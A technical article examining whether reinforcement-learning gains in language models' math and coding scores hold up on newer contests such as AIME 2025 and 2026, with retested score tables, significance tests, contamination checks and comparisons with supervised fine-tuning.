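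Copying scores from different papers combines all of these problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested seven published models, averaging scores over 32 answers per problem. Open-RS3-1.5B had a published AIME 2024 score of 46.7%, but it scored 30.9% in this retest and 29.7% in another by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The two retests also agreed closely on DeepScaleR-1.5B, which scored 38.5% and 37.0% against a published 43.1%.

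Six of the seven published AIME 2024 scores were higher than the retested ones, and the published scores averaged 5.2 points higher across all seven. On AIME 2025, the published scores for two of the models were within 1.4 points of the retests. Tu and colleagues caution that some papers used different measures, so luck and favourable settings don't fully explain these gaps. Still, comparing gains from published scores would have shown a larger advantage on AIME 2024 than the retests support.

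### Testing gains problem by problem

The starting and trained models answer the same problems, so a researcher can compare them on each problem separately. This removes the variation that comes from some problems being harder than others. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on each problem over all runs, subtracted the starting model's average from the trained model's, and applied a paired t-test to the results:

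t = average gain per problem / (standard deviation of the gains / √number of problems)

A large t means the gain is too consistent across problems for chance to be a likely cause. They also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gains and losses by size, so a few extreme ones have less influence. They counted a gain as statistically significant only if a result at least as large would occur less than 1% of the time without any real improvement.

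DeepScaleR-1.5B shows why consistency matters. Its gain of 8.0 points on AIME 2025 passed the stricter 0.1% threshold, while its gain of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 did not pass the 1% threshold. The gain on AIME 2024 must have varied more from problem to problem. The two gains are almost equal, so the threshold results don't show that the model improved more on AIME 2025.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a gain did not carry over because it was significant on the old test but not on the new one. To support that conclusion, they have to test the difference between the two gains. The two contests have different problems, so the problems can't be paired. Researchers instead calculate the gain on each problem, then compare the 30 gains from one contest with the 30 from the other as two independent groups.

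### Why more answers do not replace more problems

Sampling more answers gives a more exact score on the problems in the test. It says nothing about how the model would do on other problems of the same kind. For a gain, the two sources of uncertainty are:

variance of the average gain = (variance of true gains between problems / n) + (variance from sampling / (n × k))

Here n is the number of problems and k is the number of answers each model gives per problem. Raising k shrinks the second part towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) reported averages with standard errors from 50 answers per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025. With that many answers the second part is very small, but n is still only 90 across the three contests.

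MathArena estimates the uncertainty in a single score with a simple formula:

variance = p(1 − p) / N

In this formula, p is the model's accuracy and N is the total number of answers, four per problem. On AIME, N is 120, so a model that scores 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±8.9 points.

The formula treats the 120 answers as independent and equally likely to be right. Suppose the model always solves 15 of the problems and never solves the other 15. It will score 50% every time, so the interval is too wide as a guide to repeated runs on the same contest. The interval is too narrow as a guide to how well the model would do on another 30 problems from the same source, because the formula counts four answers to one problem as if they came from four problems. The standard error for that purpose is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which gives an interval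 of about ±18 points. The formula also leaves out the effects of settings, hardware and contamination.

Balunovic and colleagues give some reasons to trust small contests anyway. They sampled 100 answers per problem from four models, divided them into 25 sets of four, and found that the sets gave similar scores. This confirms that four answers per problem are enough for a fairly stable score on a fixed contest. They also found that AIME, HMMT and another university contest, CMIMC, ranked models in much the same order, with correlations above 80%. This second result covers different problems, but the models' AIME scores ranged from 3.3% to 95.0%, and a test can rank models that far apart without accurately measuring a gain of 5 points.

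Contests are also more balanced than random sets of problems. MathArena classifies nine AIME 2025 problems as algebra, nine as combinatorics, eight as geometry and six as number theory, counting some problems twice. If organisers keep the topics and difficulty similar each year, scores will vary less between contests than between random sets of 30 problems. Calculations that treat the problems as random draws, including the example below, may therefore overstate the uncertainty somewhat.

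### A worked example

Suppose a model improves from 20% to 40% on an earlier benchmark and from 15% to 22% on a later one, each with 30 problems. The gains are 20 and 7 points, a difference of 13, so almost two-thirds of the earlier gain seems to disappear on the later test.

The gain will not be the same on every problem. The model might go from never solving one problem to solving it most of the time, make no progress on another and get worse on a third. Suppose the gains have a standard deviation of 0.3 across problems in each test, or 30 points, including any remaining sampling noise. The standard error of the difference is then:

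√(0.3²/30 + 0.3²/30) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 points

The observed difference between the two gains is 1.7 times its standard error. If the true gains were equal, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 28 points. The data are consistent with both a gain that carried over completely and one that existed only on the old test.

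Testing each gain separately against zero makes the results look more decisive than they are. Each gain has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the 20-point gain on the old benchmark is clearly above zero and the 7-point gain on the new one is not. A paper that reported only these two significance tests could easily claim that the improvement was limited to the old benchmark.

The researcher would need about 84 problems in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points at the usual 5% threshold, and about 565 to detect a true difference of 5 points. The four answer-based contests that MathArena used in 2025 contain 130 problems in total. With 130 problems in each test, the standard error falls to 3.7 points, which is low enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Combining contests works best if the researcher chooses them before seeing the results.

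The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 0.3. The significance results for DeepScaleR-1.5B imply a standard deviation of less than 0.13 on AIME 2025 and more than 0.18 on AIME 2024. If it were 0.15 in the example, the standard error would be 3.9 points and the evidence for a real difference would be strong. Readers can't calculate the standard deviation from average scores, so they need the results for each problem.

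### What papers should report

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for papers that claim a gain from RLVR. Its first requirement is that the starting and trained models get the same number of attempts. Some papers report pass@k for the trained model, meaning the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, but pass@1 for the starting model. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 20% and its pass@8 is 83%, so this comparison would show a large gain even if the two models were identical. Tu and colleagues also ask for accuracy at a range of values of k, with the same sampling settings for both models.

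It also calls for at least three seeds, with an average and either a standard deviation or a confidence interval. Three seeds are too few for AIME. The score of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024 still has a standard deviation of 3.6 points with three runs, and Tu and colleagues themselves estimate the noise from seeds and settings on AIME at 3 to 5 points. Three runs are more reasonable for a test the size of MATH-500.

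Papers should also report how often each model declines to answer. In a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A model can therefore score higher overall by guessing more. This matters less on AIME, where a random guess among 1,000 possible answers is almost never right.

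The last requirement is a contamination screen. Researchers should search whatever training data they can access for exact and approximate matches, and give the model problems truncated to several lengths. They should also include at least one clean test on which the model can't reconstruct the missing text, even when it has seen most of the problem. Applied strictly, this condition could exclude a new contest, because models can sometimes guess how a problem ends, as Llama3.1-8B apparently did on AIME 2025. Comparing the model with others that are unlikely to have seen the test would avoid this problem. The screen can also miss a leak, so researchers should still check the dates.

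The clean test makes it possible to compare gains on old and new tests, though the standard does not require researchers to do so. Chandak and colleagues also ask research groups to release their model weights and the individual answers behind their reported scores. If a group released these answers for both the starting and trained models, anyone could calculate the gain on each problem and check whether the gains on the old and new tests differ by more than chance would produce.

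## What later tests have shown about reinforcement-learning gains

On contests newer than the starting model, gains from reinforcement learning have ranged from zero to 30 points, depending heavily on the starting model. Two well-known gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had memorised parts of the older tests, disappeared on AIME 2025. Gains on most other models held up or shrank somewhat. The evidence is best for small open models, because anyone can download the starting and trained versions and test them side by side.

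### Models built on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, made by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to imitate R1's solutions. The model was small enough for university groups to train further, and many did. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested twelve of the resulting models. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over ten runs, in per cent, and gains in percentage points. A dagger marks gains statistically significant at the 1% level.

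| Model | Public by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gain, 2024 | Gain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | January 2025 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | | |
| L1-Exact | March 2025 | 24.4 ± 3.3 | 22.3 ± 4.2 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| L1-Max | March 2025 | 27.7 ± 4.2 | 21.0 ± 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Open-RS1 | March 2025 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | March 2025 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
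| Open-RS3 | March 2025 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| ZR1-1.5B | October 2025 | 30.3 ± 4.6 | 24.0 ± 3.8 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| II-Thought | April 2025 | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | April 2025 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | March 2025 | 36.3 ± 4.6 | 26.5 ± 3.7 | +7.6† | +4.2 |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | +8.3 | +8.0† |
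| DisCO | May 2025 | 39.0 ± 4.5 | 31.7 ± 4.8 | +10.3 | +9.4† |
| Nemotron | May 2025 | 48.3 ± 6.3 | 33.0 ± 5.1 | +19.6† | +10.7† |

Seven of the twelve models gained less than 4 points on both contests. Developers trained the two L1 models for a different purpose, to write shorter answers. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024, but that gain was not significant either.

Hochlehnert and colleagues take the results as a sign that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting. They write that II-Thought and FastCuRL improved on AIME 2024 but that the gains did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. However, II-Thought's 3.3-point gain on AIME 2024 was not significant either, so there was little to carry over. FastCuRL's gain was 3.4 points smaller on AIME 2025, but random variation between runs alone gives that difference a standard error of 2.9 points.

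Across all twelve models, the average gain was 4.6 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AIME 2025. All twelve gains on a contest are measured from the same starting score, so an unlucky set of runs for the starting model shifts them all in the same direction. The shared error in the difference between the contests is about 2.2 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 1.4 points. Three gains were significant on AIME 2025 and only two on AIME 2024. The table is therefore poor evidence of general overfitting to AIME 2024, but much better evidence that most of this training did little to improve scores on either contest.

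Nemotron is the most likely exception. Nvidia trained it with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, and its gain fell from 19.6 points on the older test to 10.7 on AIME 2025. The difference is 2.6 times the standard error from sampling. The gain also shrinks when measured in odds, which rose 2.3-fold on the older test and 1.7-fold on AIME 2025. Leaked problems or tuning may explain part of the gain on the older test, but Nemotron still gained more on AIME 2025 than any other model in the group.

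AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, so its problems were new to the starting model. Most of the trained models came out one to three months after the contest and could have been trained on them. Such a leak would have raised the AIME 2025 gains, so it cannot explain why most of them were so small, but it could have helped DisCO and Nemotron. DeepScaleR's significant gain is the least likely to come from a leak, because the model was released within days of the exams, which left almost no time to train on their problems.

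### Models built on Qwen2.5

Other groups started from Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released in September 2024, or from DeepSeek's larger distilled models. AIME 2025 is newer than every starting model in the next table. The table uses the same units and dagger symbol.

| Starting model (AIME 2024, AIME 2025) | Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gain, 2024 | Gain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
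| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (20.7, 8.7) | SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| | LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| | Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| | LUFFY-Zero | 26.7 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 5.7 | +6.0 | +14.6† |
| | Sky-T1 | 19.3 ± 2.6 | 21.0 ± 3.9 | −1.4 | +12.3† |
| Qwen2.5-7B (8.0, 3.7) | SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 2.7 | +6.0 | +0.6 |
| | Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | +11.7 | +12.0 |
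| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (52.3, 39.0) | Skywork-OR1 | 60.7 ± 4.7 | 49.7 ± 6.2 | +8.4† | +10.7† |
| Qwen2.5-32B (8.0, 2.3) | DAPO | 43.0 ± 4.0 | 32.3 ± 6.1 | +35.0† | +30.0† |

SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero all did well on larger tests that are older than Qwen2.5. They scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, up from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64.3%. On OlympiadBench, a large collection of olympiad problems, they scored between 39.3% and 43.8%, up from 29.0%. All these gains were significant, but none of the three models gained more than 2.0 points on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues also describe the models' AIME 2024 gains as significant, but their table marks none of them as significant.

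LIMR and Oat-Zero are the clearest cases of a gain that appeared only on the old contest. The gain on the old contest exceeded the gain on the new one by 10.9 points for LIMR and 7.2 for Oat-Zero, with a sampling standard error of a little over 2 points in each case. Repeating the runs would almost certainly give the same pattern, but it is less certain that other contests would. LIMR's 10-point gain on AIME 2024 was not significant at the 1% level, so the gains on individual problems had a standard deviation of at least 20 points. The model improved a lot on a few problems and little on the rest. Recalled answers would produce this pattern, but so would a narrow skill that suited those few problems.

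Memorisation is the more likely explanation here because other researchers found signs of it in the same starting model. Wu and colleagues showed that the model could complete AIME 2024 problems but not AIME 2025 ones. Shao and colleagues trained it with random rewards, which raised its AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points but did little for its AIME 2025 score. LIMR's training raised the AIME 2024 score by about as much as random rewards did, and the AIME 2025 score by no more than they did.

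The difficulty of AIME 2025 is a weaker explanation. DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised its score by 31.6 points on AIME 2024 and 30.3 on AIME 2025. LUFFY-Zero and Sky-T1 also gained far more on AIME 2025 than LIMR and Oat-Zero did, so models of this size can improve on it. However, the comparison is complicated by answer length, because Hochlehnert and colleagues limited models based on Qwen2.5-Math to 4,096 tokens and gave the others 32,768. Some of the missing gain on AIME 2025 may be due to solutions being cut off at the limit. LUFFY also trains on solutions from a stronger model, so its gain is not due to reinforcement learning alone.

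In other tests, the gains carried over to the newer contest. Open Reasoner Zero gained about 12 points on each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, although neither gain was statistically significant at the 1% level. Skywork-OR1 gained slightly more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. DAPO gained 35.0 points on AIME 2024 and 30.0 on AIME 2025, but its odds of a correct answer rose 9-fold on the older contest and 20-fold on the newer one, so the two measures disagree about which gain was smaller. Dates alone cannot rule out an overlap between the DAPO problem set and AIME 2025, but the overlap would have to cover about nine of the contest's 30 problems to explain a 30-point gain.

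The starting scores remain a source of error. Between an earlier version of the paper and the final one, Qwen2.5-7B's reported score rose from 3.3% to 8.0% on AIME 2024 and from 0.0% to 3.7% on AIME 2025. This reduced Open Reasoner Zero's gain on AIME 2025 from 15.7 to 12.0 points, although the trained model's score did not change. Chandak and colleagues had warned about this kind of error in the papers they reviewed.

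Further reinforcement learning also brings smaller gains when the starting model has already had a lot of it. INTELLECT-2, which its developers trained from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, scored 1.1 points lower than QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 and 2.7 points lower on AIME 2025. Both contests took place before QwQ-32B was released in March 2025, so neither is a benchmark published after training, but leaked problems can hardly explain why the scores didn't improve.

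### How supervised fine-tuning compares

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that gains from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carried over to AIME 2025 more consistently than RL gains did. OpenThinker-7B, for example, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning raised its score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025, gains of 18.2 and 18.7 points. R1 was public before the 2025 contest, so its weights could not have contained memorised solutions to it. A later model in the series, OpenThinker3, gained 54.4 and 49.7 points, but its training problems and teacher model may both be newer than the contest, so that result is harder to interpret.

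The fall in scores between the two contests is weaker evidence for SFT. Hochlehnert and colleagues treat a pronounced fall as a sign that reinforcement learning has overfitted, but scores fell further for some SFT models than for DeepScaleR. OpenR1 scored 12.8 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and OpenThinker2 scored 12.0 points lower, compared with 6.7 for DeepScaleR.

The two kinds of training also had different advantages. An SFT model learns to copy a teacher model that can already solve many AIME problems, while a model trained with RLVR has to find the right answers itself. The models built on R1-Distill had already received most of what imitation could give them before reinforcement learning began. The grouping is also uncertain, because Eurus2 Prime appears among the SFT models in the paper's results but under reinforcement learning in its list of training methods.

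The paper's final results no longer support one of its claims of overfitting. In an earlier version, OpenThinker2 scored 81.6% on MATH-500 and 46.9% on OlympiadBench, below the original OpenThinker's 88.3% and 55.6%. The researchers attributed this to training data chosen to suit particular benchmarks. In the final version, OpenThinker2 scores 94.4% and 70.6% and beats OpenThinker on all six tests, but the text still repeats the claim. A low score on a test that a developer did not report can result from the evaluation as easily as from overfitting.

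### Large models on the 2025 contests

The large reasoning models did well on contests held after their release. The next table gives scores from Balunovic and colleagues for models that were public before AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025. The 95% intervals reach almost ±9 points. The "effort" setting controls how long OpenAI's models reason before they answer.

| Model | Released | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
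|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| o1, medium effort | December 2024 | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | January 2025 | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | January 2025 | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | January 2025 | 86.7% | 67.5% |

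The top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. At high effort, o3-mini reached that level on problems it could not have memorised from the contests themselves. Balunovic and colleagues concluded that reasoning models' performance on older contests generalises well to newer ones. They also found that AIME 2024 scores were often 10 to 20 points too high, but the models still performed well after allowing for this.

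The results are weaker evidence of how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI has not released o1's starting model, so nobody outside the company can measure o1's improvement over it. GPT-4o is an older model with a different training history, so the 70-point gap between it and o1 reflects the combined effect of every change OpenAI made.

DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison. R1 scored 45.0 points above V3 on AIME 2025 and 28.4 above it on HMMT, and both descend from the same base model. But V3 had its own post-training, and R1's training included SFT as well as reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, which skipped the SFT, would isolate reinforcement learning better, but DeepSeek reported its 62-point gain on AIME 2024. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which had only SFT on R1's solutions, came within 10 points of R1 on both contests. Another model can therefore acquire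 much of the ability by imitation, even if reinforcement learning originally produced it.

Some of the difference between models' scores comes from the length of their reasoning. On AIME 2025, o3-mini gained 38.4 points when testers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, with no further training. Reinforcement learning may raise scores partly by teaching models to reason for longer. That is a real gain if users have the time and money for long answers, but it makes comparisons between models with different answer lengths hard to interpret.

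Unlike the other models, Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-reasoning has scores from before and after reinforcement learning, which show a gain of 14.9 points, to 78.0%, on AIME 2025. Balunovic and colleagues tested the trained version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and measured 74.2% (±7.8 points) on the same contest. This supports Microsoft's final score but does not confirm the gain, because they did not test the starting model. On HMMT, held the same month, the trained model scored 46.7%.

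High scores on short-answer contests did not guarantee good proofs. Balunovic and colleagues tested six models on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and human judges graded the results out of 42. Each model wrote 32 attempts per problem and chose the best one. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 2.9 points, although it had scored 89.2% on the short-answer AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models released before the olympiad, scored 13.3. One judge estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without the selection step. Current models are far stronger, but the comparison shows that gains on newly published problems can depend heavily on the form of the test.

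### Gains on AIME 2026

The contests of February 2026 are newer than most of the starting models that academic groups have used. The best-controlled results compare a trained model with its starting model on AIME 2026. All the starting models in the table were released by Alibaba between September 2024 and August 2025, and the scores come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Starting model | Training | Gain on AIME 2026 (pass@1) |
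|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LUFFY | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Seirênes | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | DAPO | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Seirênes | +14.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | DAPO | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Seirênes | +4.6 |

Seirênes gained an average of 10.4 points on the new contest across the three models. Its average gains over all seven mathematics tests in the paper, old and new, ranged from 7.2 to 10.2 points, so the new result was at least in line with the rest. DAPO, which is closer to the RLVR that most groups use, gained an average of only 3.2 points, or about one problem out of 30. Its much larger gain on Qwen2.5-32B came from a base model that scored only 2.3% on AIME 2025, whereas the models in this table had already been through Alibaba's post-training and had less room to improve.

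*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) offers a different comparison on the same contest. It includes two ways of training Qwen3 base models. One rewards correct answers. The other, EM-RL, rewards a model for being confident, whether or not its answers are right. If both runs begin with the same model, their starting score cancels out:

(score with correct rewards − starting score) − (score with EM-RL − starting score) = score with correct rewards − score with EM-RL

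The result is the extra gain from correct rewards, in points.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +4.5 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +14.9 | +11.4 | +12.2 |

Alibaba released these models in April 2025, so only AIME 2026 is newer. Roughly three-quarters or more of the extra gain on AIME 2024 remained on AIME 2026, which favours the view that checking answers teaches a model something it can use on new problems. The difference between the two methods does not measure how much either improved on the untrained model, and it would look larger if EM-RL made the model worse. The published deviations are at most about 0.3 points, too small to cover the usual variation between runs on a 30-problem contest, let alone between training runs.

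### One attempt or many

A model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, can rise after reinforcement learning because it solves new problems or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving the models from before and after training k attempts per problem and counting the problems each solves at least once (pass@k). If training only made the model more reliable, the original model should catch up as k grows.

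*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared three training runs with their common base model. Math-RLVR used mathematics problems, Web-RLVR used another set of questions with checkable answers, and Chat-RM used open-ended chat scored by a reward model (a model trained to rate answers). With only a few attempts per problem, all three beat the base model on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. With 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2026, the base model and Web-RLVR each solved 36.7% of the problems, Math-RLVR solved 30.0% and Chat-RM solved 26.7%.

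These percentages correspond to 11, 11, nine and eight problems, so the base model leads by at most three problems. Each model gave 32 answers to each problem, and a single lucky answer was enough to count the problem as solved. The result fits the view that training mainly improved reliability, but a second set of answers could easily change the order. Chat-RM's training was not aimed at mathematics, yet with few attempts it did better than the other two runs on AIME 2024, so an improvement on a new mathematics contest need not come from learning more mathematics.

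Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar, minor loss in DeepScaleR and FastCuRL, which fell behind their starting model as the number of attempts rose towards 128. The distilled model and OpenThinker3-1.5B, both trained by SFT, stayed ahead of their own starting models.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a 2025 study that made the same comparison on two older tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. At most 1% of the problems could be solved by the trained model but not by the starting model. Memorisation and guessing both favour the starting model in this study. If it has memorised an answer, it is likely to produce it at least once in 1,024 attempts, and the problem then counts as one it could already solve. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 integers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time, compared with 3% for 32 guesses.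 The AIME 2026 comparison is small, but memorisation and guessing affect it less.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. According to *What Outcome RL Buys*, Nemotron's developers reported that prolonged training does, while studies that break down the gains find better execution on problems already within reach. The paper points out that all this evidence is observational, because nobody had supplied a piece of missing knowledge and tested whether reinforcement learning could teach it.

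### Programming problems

There is less evidence for code. Papers on reinforcement learning often report scores on HumanEval and MBPP, which are older than any of the models discussed here. Spiesberger and colleagues found a near copy of every MBPP problem in public training data. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench covers problems up to April 2025, the month Alibaba released Qwen3, so it can't serve as a later benchmark for Qwen3 models.

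In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, training with correct rewards beat EM-RL on LiveCode problems by 2.6 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 2.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2026, the larger model's advantage was 12.2 points. The code scores are weaker evidence of generalisation because, unless the problems came from after April 2025, Qwen3 could have been trained on them before this reinforcement learning began.

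Balunovic and colleagues gave six models the 20 most recent puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose mathematical puzzles usually require a program to solve, and let them run code up to 20 times per puzzle. GPT-5 solved 55.0%, o4-mini 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.5%, with margins of error of 7 to 11 points. On AIME 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 4 points apart, at 91.7% and 87.5%. A model's score on one kind of new problem was therefore a poor predictor of its score on another. None of the six has a public starting model, so the test cannot show how much of their programming ability came from reinforcement learning.

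## Why unseen problems may still be familiar in kind

The AIME has 30 new problems every February, but the answer format and topics stay the same, and most of the methods have appeared in past contests. Models practise on those contests because the usual problem sets for reinforcement learning include them. A model that scores higher on AIME 2026 after such practice cannot have remembered the answers, but it may have learned only how to do AIME problems. Its score doesn't show whether it would also do better on a proof, or on a question that needs an unfamiliar idea.

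To test whether reinforcement-learning gains extend to unfamiliar kinds of problem, researchers need test problems that differ in kind from the training problems as well as being newer. Some have done this with small open models by controlling exactly what the model is trained on and then testing it on measurably different problems.

### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, began with the opposite experiment and let models train on the test. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied random rewards.) They took benchmarks that come in two parts, a training split and a test split, and trained one copy of a model on each with GRPO. Both copies then sat the test split. The Oracle Performance Gap, or OPG, compares the two results:

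OPG = (score of the copy trained on the test split − score of the copy trained on the training split) / (score of the copy trained on the test split)

If the two copies score 80% and 60%, the OPG is 25%. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent. DeepScaler is a collection of about 40,000 problems from AIME, AMC and other sources, and HeadQA consists of Spanish medical exam questions.

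| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on a tenth of the training split | Trained on all of it | Trained on the test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

The gap was also close to zero for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for Llama-3-8B, and when DAPO replaced GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen problems is no longer enough to establish generalisation, because seeing the problems in advance doesn't help. They attribute this to the benchmarks, whose two halves they think are too similar.

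However, successful learning would also produce a small gap. A student who does as well after studying past papers as after studying the exam itself has learned everything from the past papers that the exam could have taught. The OPG therefore cannot distinguish between a model that generalises well and a test that requires little generalisation.

The scores suggest a third explanation, which is that the model memorised few of the answers when it trained on the test. It scored 74.0% on MATH, whereas a model that had memorised the answers would score close to 100%. GRPO makes memorisation unlikely on hard problems, because there is nothing to reward when every sampled answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question, and a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all five wrong about 77% of the time. The model therefore learns least from the hard problems,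 where knowing the answers would raise its score most.

The model did not learn much content from the training split either. On three of the four benchmarks, training on a tenth of the split produced at least 90% of the full gain. On HeadQA, that tenth produced a gain of 20.7 points, and the model is unlikely to have learned so much medicine from so few questions. It more likely got better at using what it already knew and at giving answers in the expected form, as OLMo-2 seemed to do under random rewards.

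Chen and colleagues contrast these results with SFT, where the gap ranged from 4.7% to 36.0%. SFT mostly lowered the models' scores, which weakens the contrast. Even after SFT on the test questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 64.2% on MATH, down from 68.8% before training. The same happened in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. In two others, both on HeadQA, the scores before and after SFT match to two decimal places, which looks more like a copying error than a result.

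For later benchmarks, the experiment mainly shows that a leak into a short GRPO run may inflate scores very little. Wang and colleagues found the same when they added leaked questions to GRPO after clean SFT. These results don't cover leaks in pre-training, where Qwen2.5 may have seen both halves of MATH. Chen and colleagues dismiss this worry because training raised the scores, but random rewards also raised the scores of a related Qwen model that had memorised much of MATH-500. Their check on Llama-3-8B is better evidence. The model scored 43.75% on MATH after training on one split and 43.82% after training on the other, but they do not give its untrained score, so the training may have had no effect.

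### Distance, difficulty and false rules

Chen and colleagues then looked for tests on which the trained models would do worse. In the first, they used software that turns each problem's text into a list of numbers, so that problems with similar meanings lie close together. They trained on 2,000 closely grouped problems, sorted the remaining 42,785 into five bands by distance from that group, and drew 80 test problems from each band. The gains, in percentage points, shrank with distance:

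| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The losses in the last column are only two or three problems out of 80, so they weakly support the paper's claim that training made the models worse on distant problems. If gains vary between problems as much as in the earlier worked example, each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The drop in gains from the closest band to the farthest is better supported, at about twice its standard error for the larger model. Differences in difficulty could explain some of this drop, since problems far from the training group may also be harder, or so easy that they leave no room for improvement. The paper does not give the starting scores for each band.

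For a model trained on old contests, a new AIME would presumably fall in the bands nearest the training data. This evidence suggests that the model's score on it would be a poor guide to performance in the distant bands.

For the second test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded MATH problems from level 1 (one or two routine steps) to level 5 (reasoning from first principles), and the researchers trained a separate model on each level. The five 7-billion-parameter models had similar average scores across all levels, between 78.6% and 80.1%. However, the model trained on level 5 solved 64.0% of the level-5 problems, while the other four averaged 54.9%.

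A separate test used problems the model had not practised on, about 40 at each level judging by the steps between scores. Training on level 5 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's level-5 score by only 2.5 points on these new problems, compared with 12 on the practised ones. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, gaining 25 points on new problems and 3 on practised ones. The researchers had picked each model's checkpoint by its score on the new problems. They conclude that training on hard problems helps with easy ones more than training on easy problems helps with hard ones. That is plausible, but 40 problems a level, used for both selection and testing, cannot establish it.

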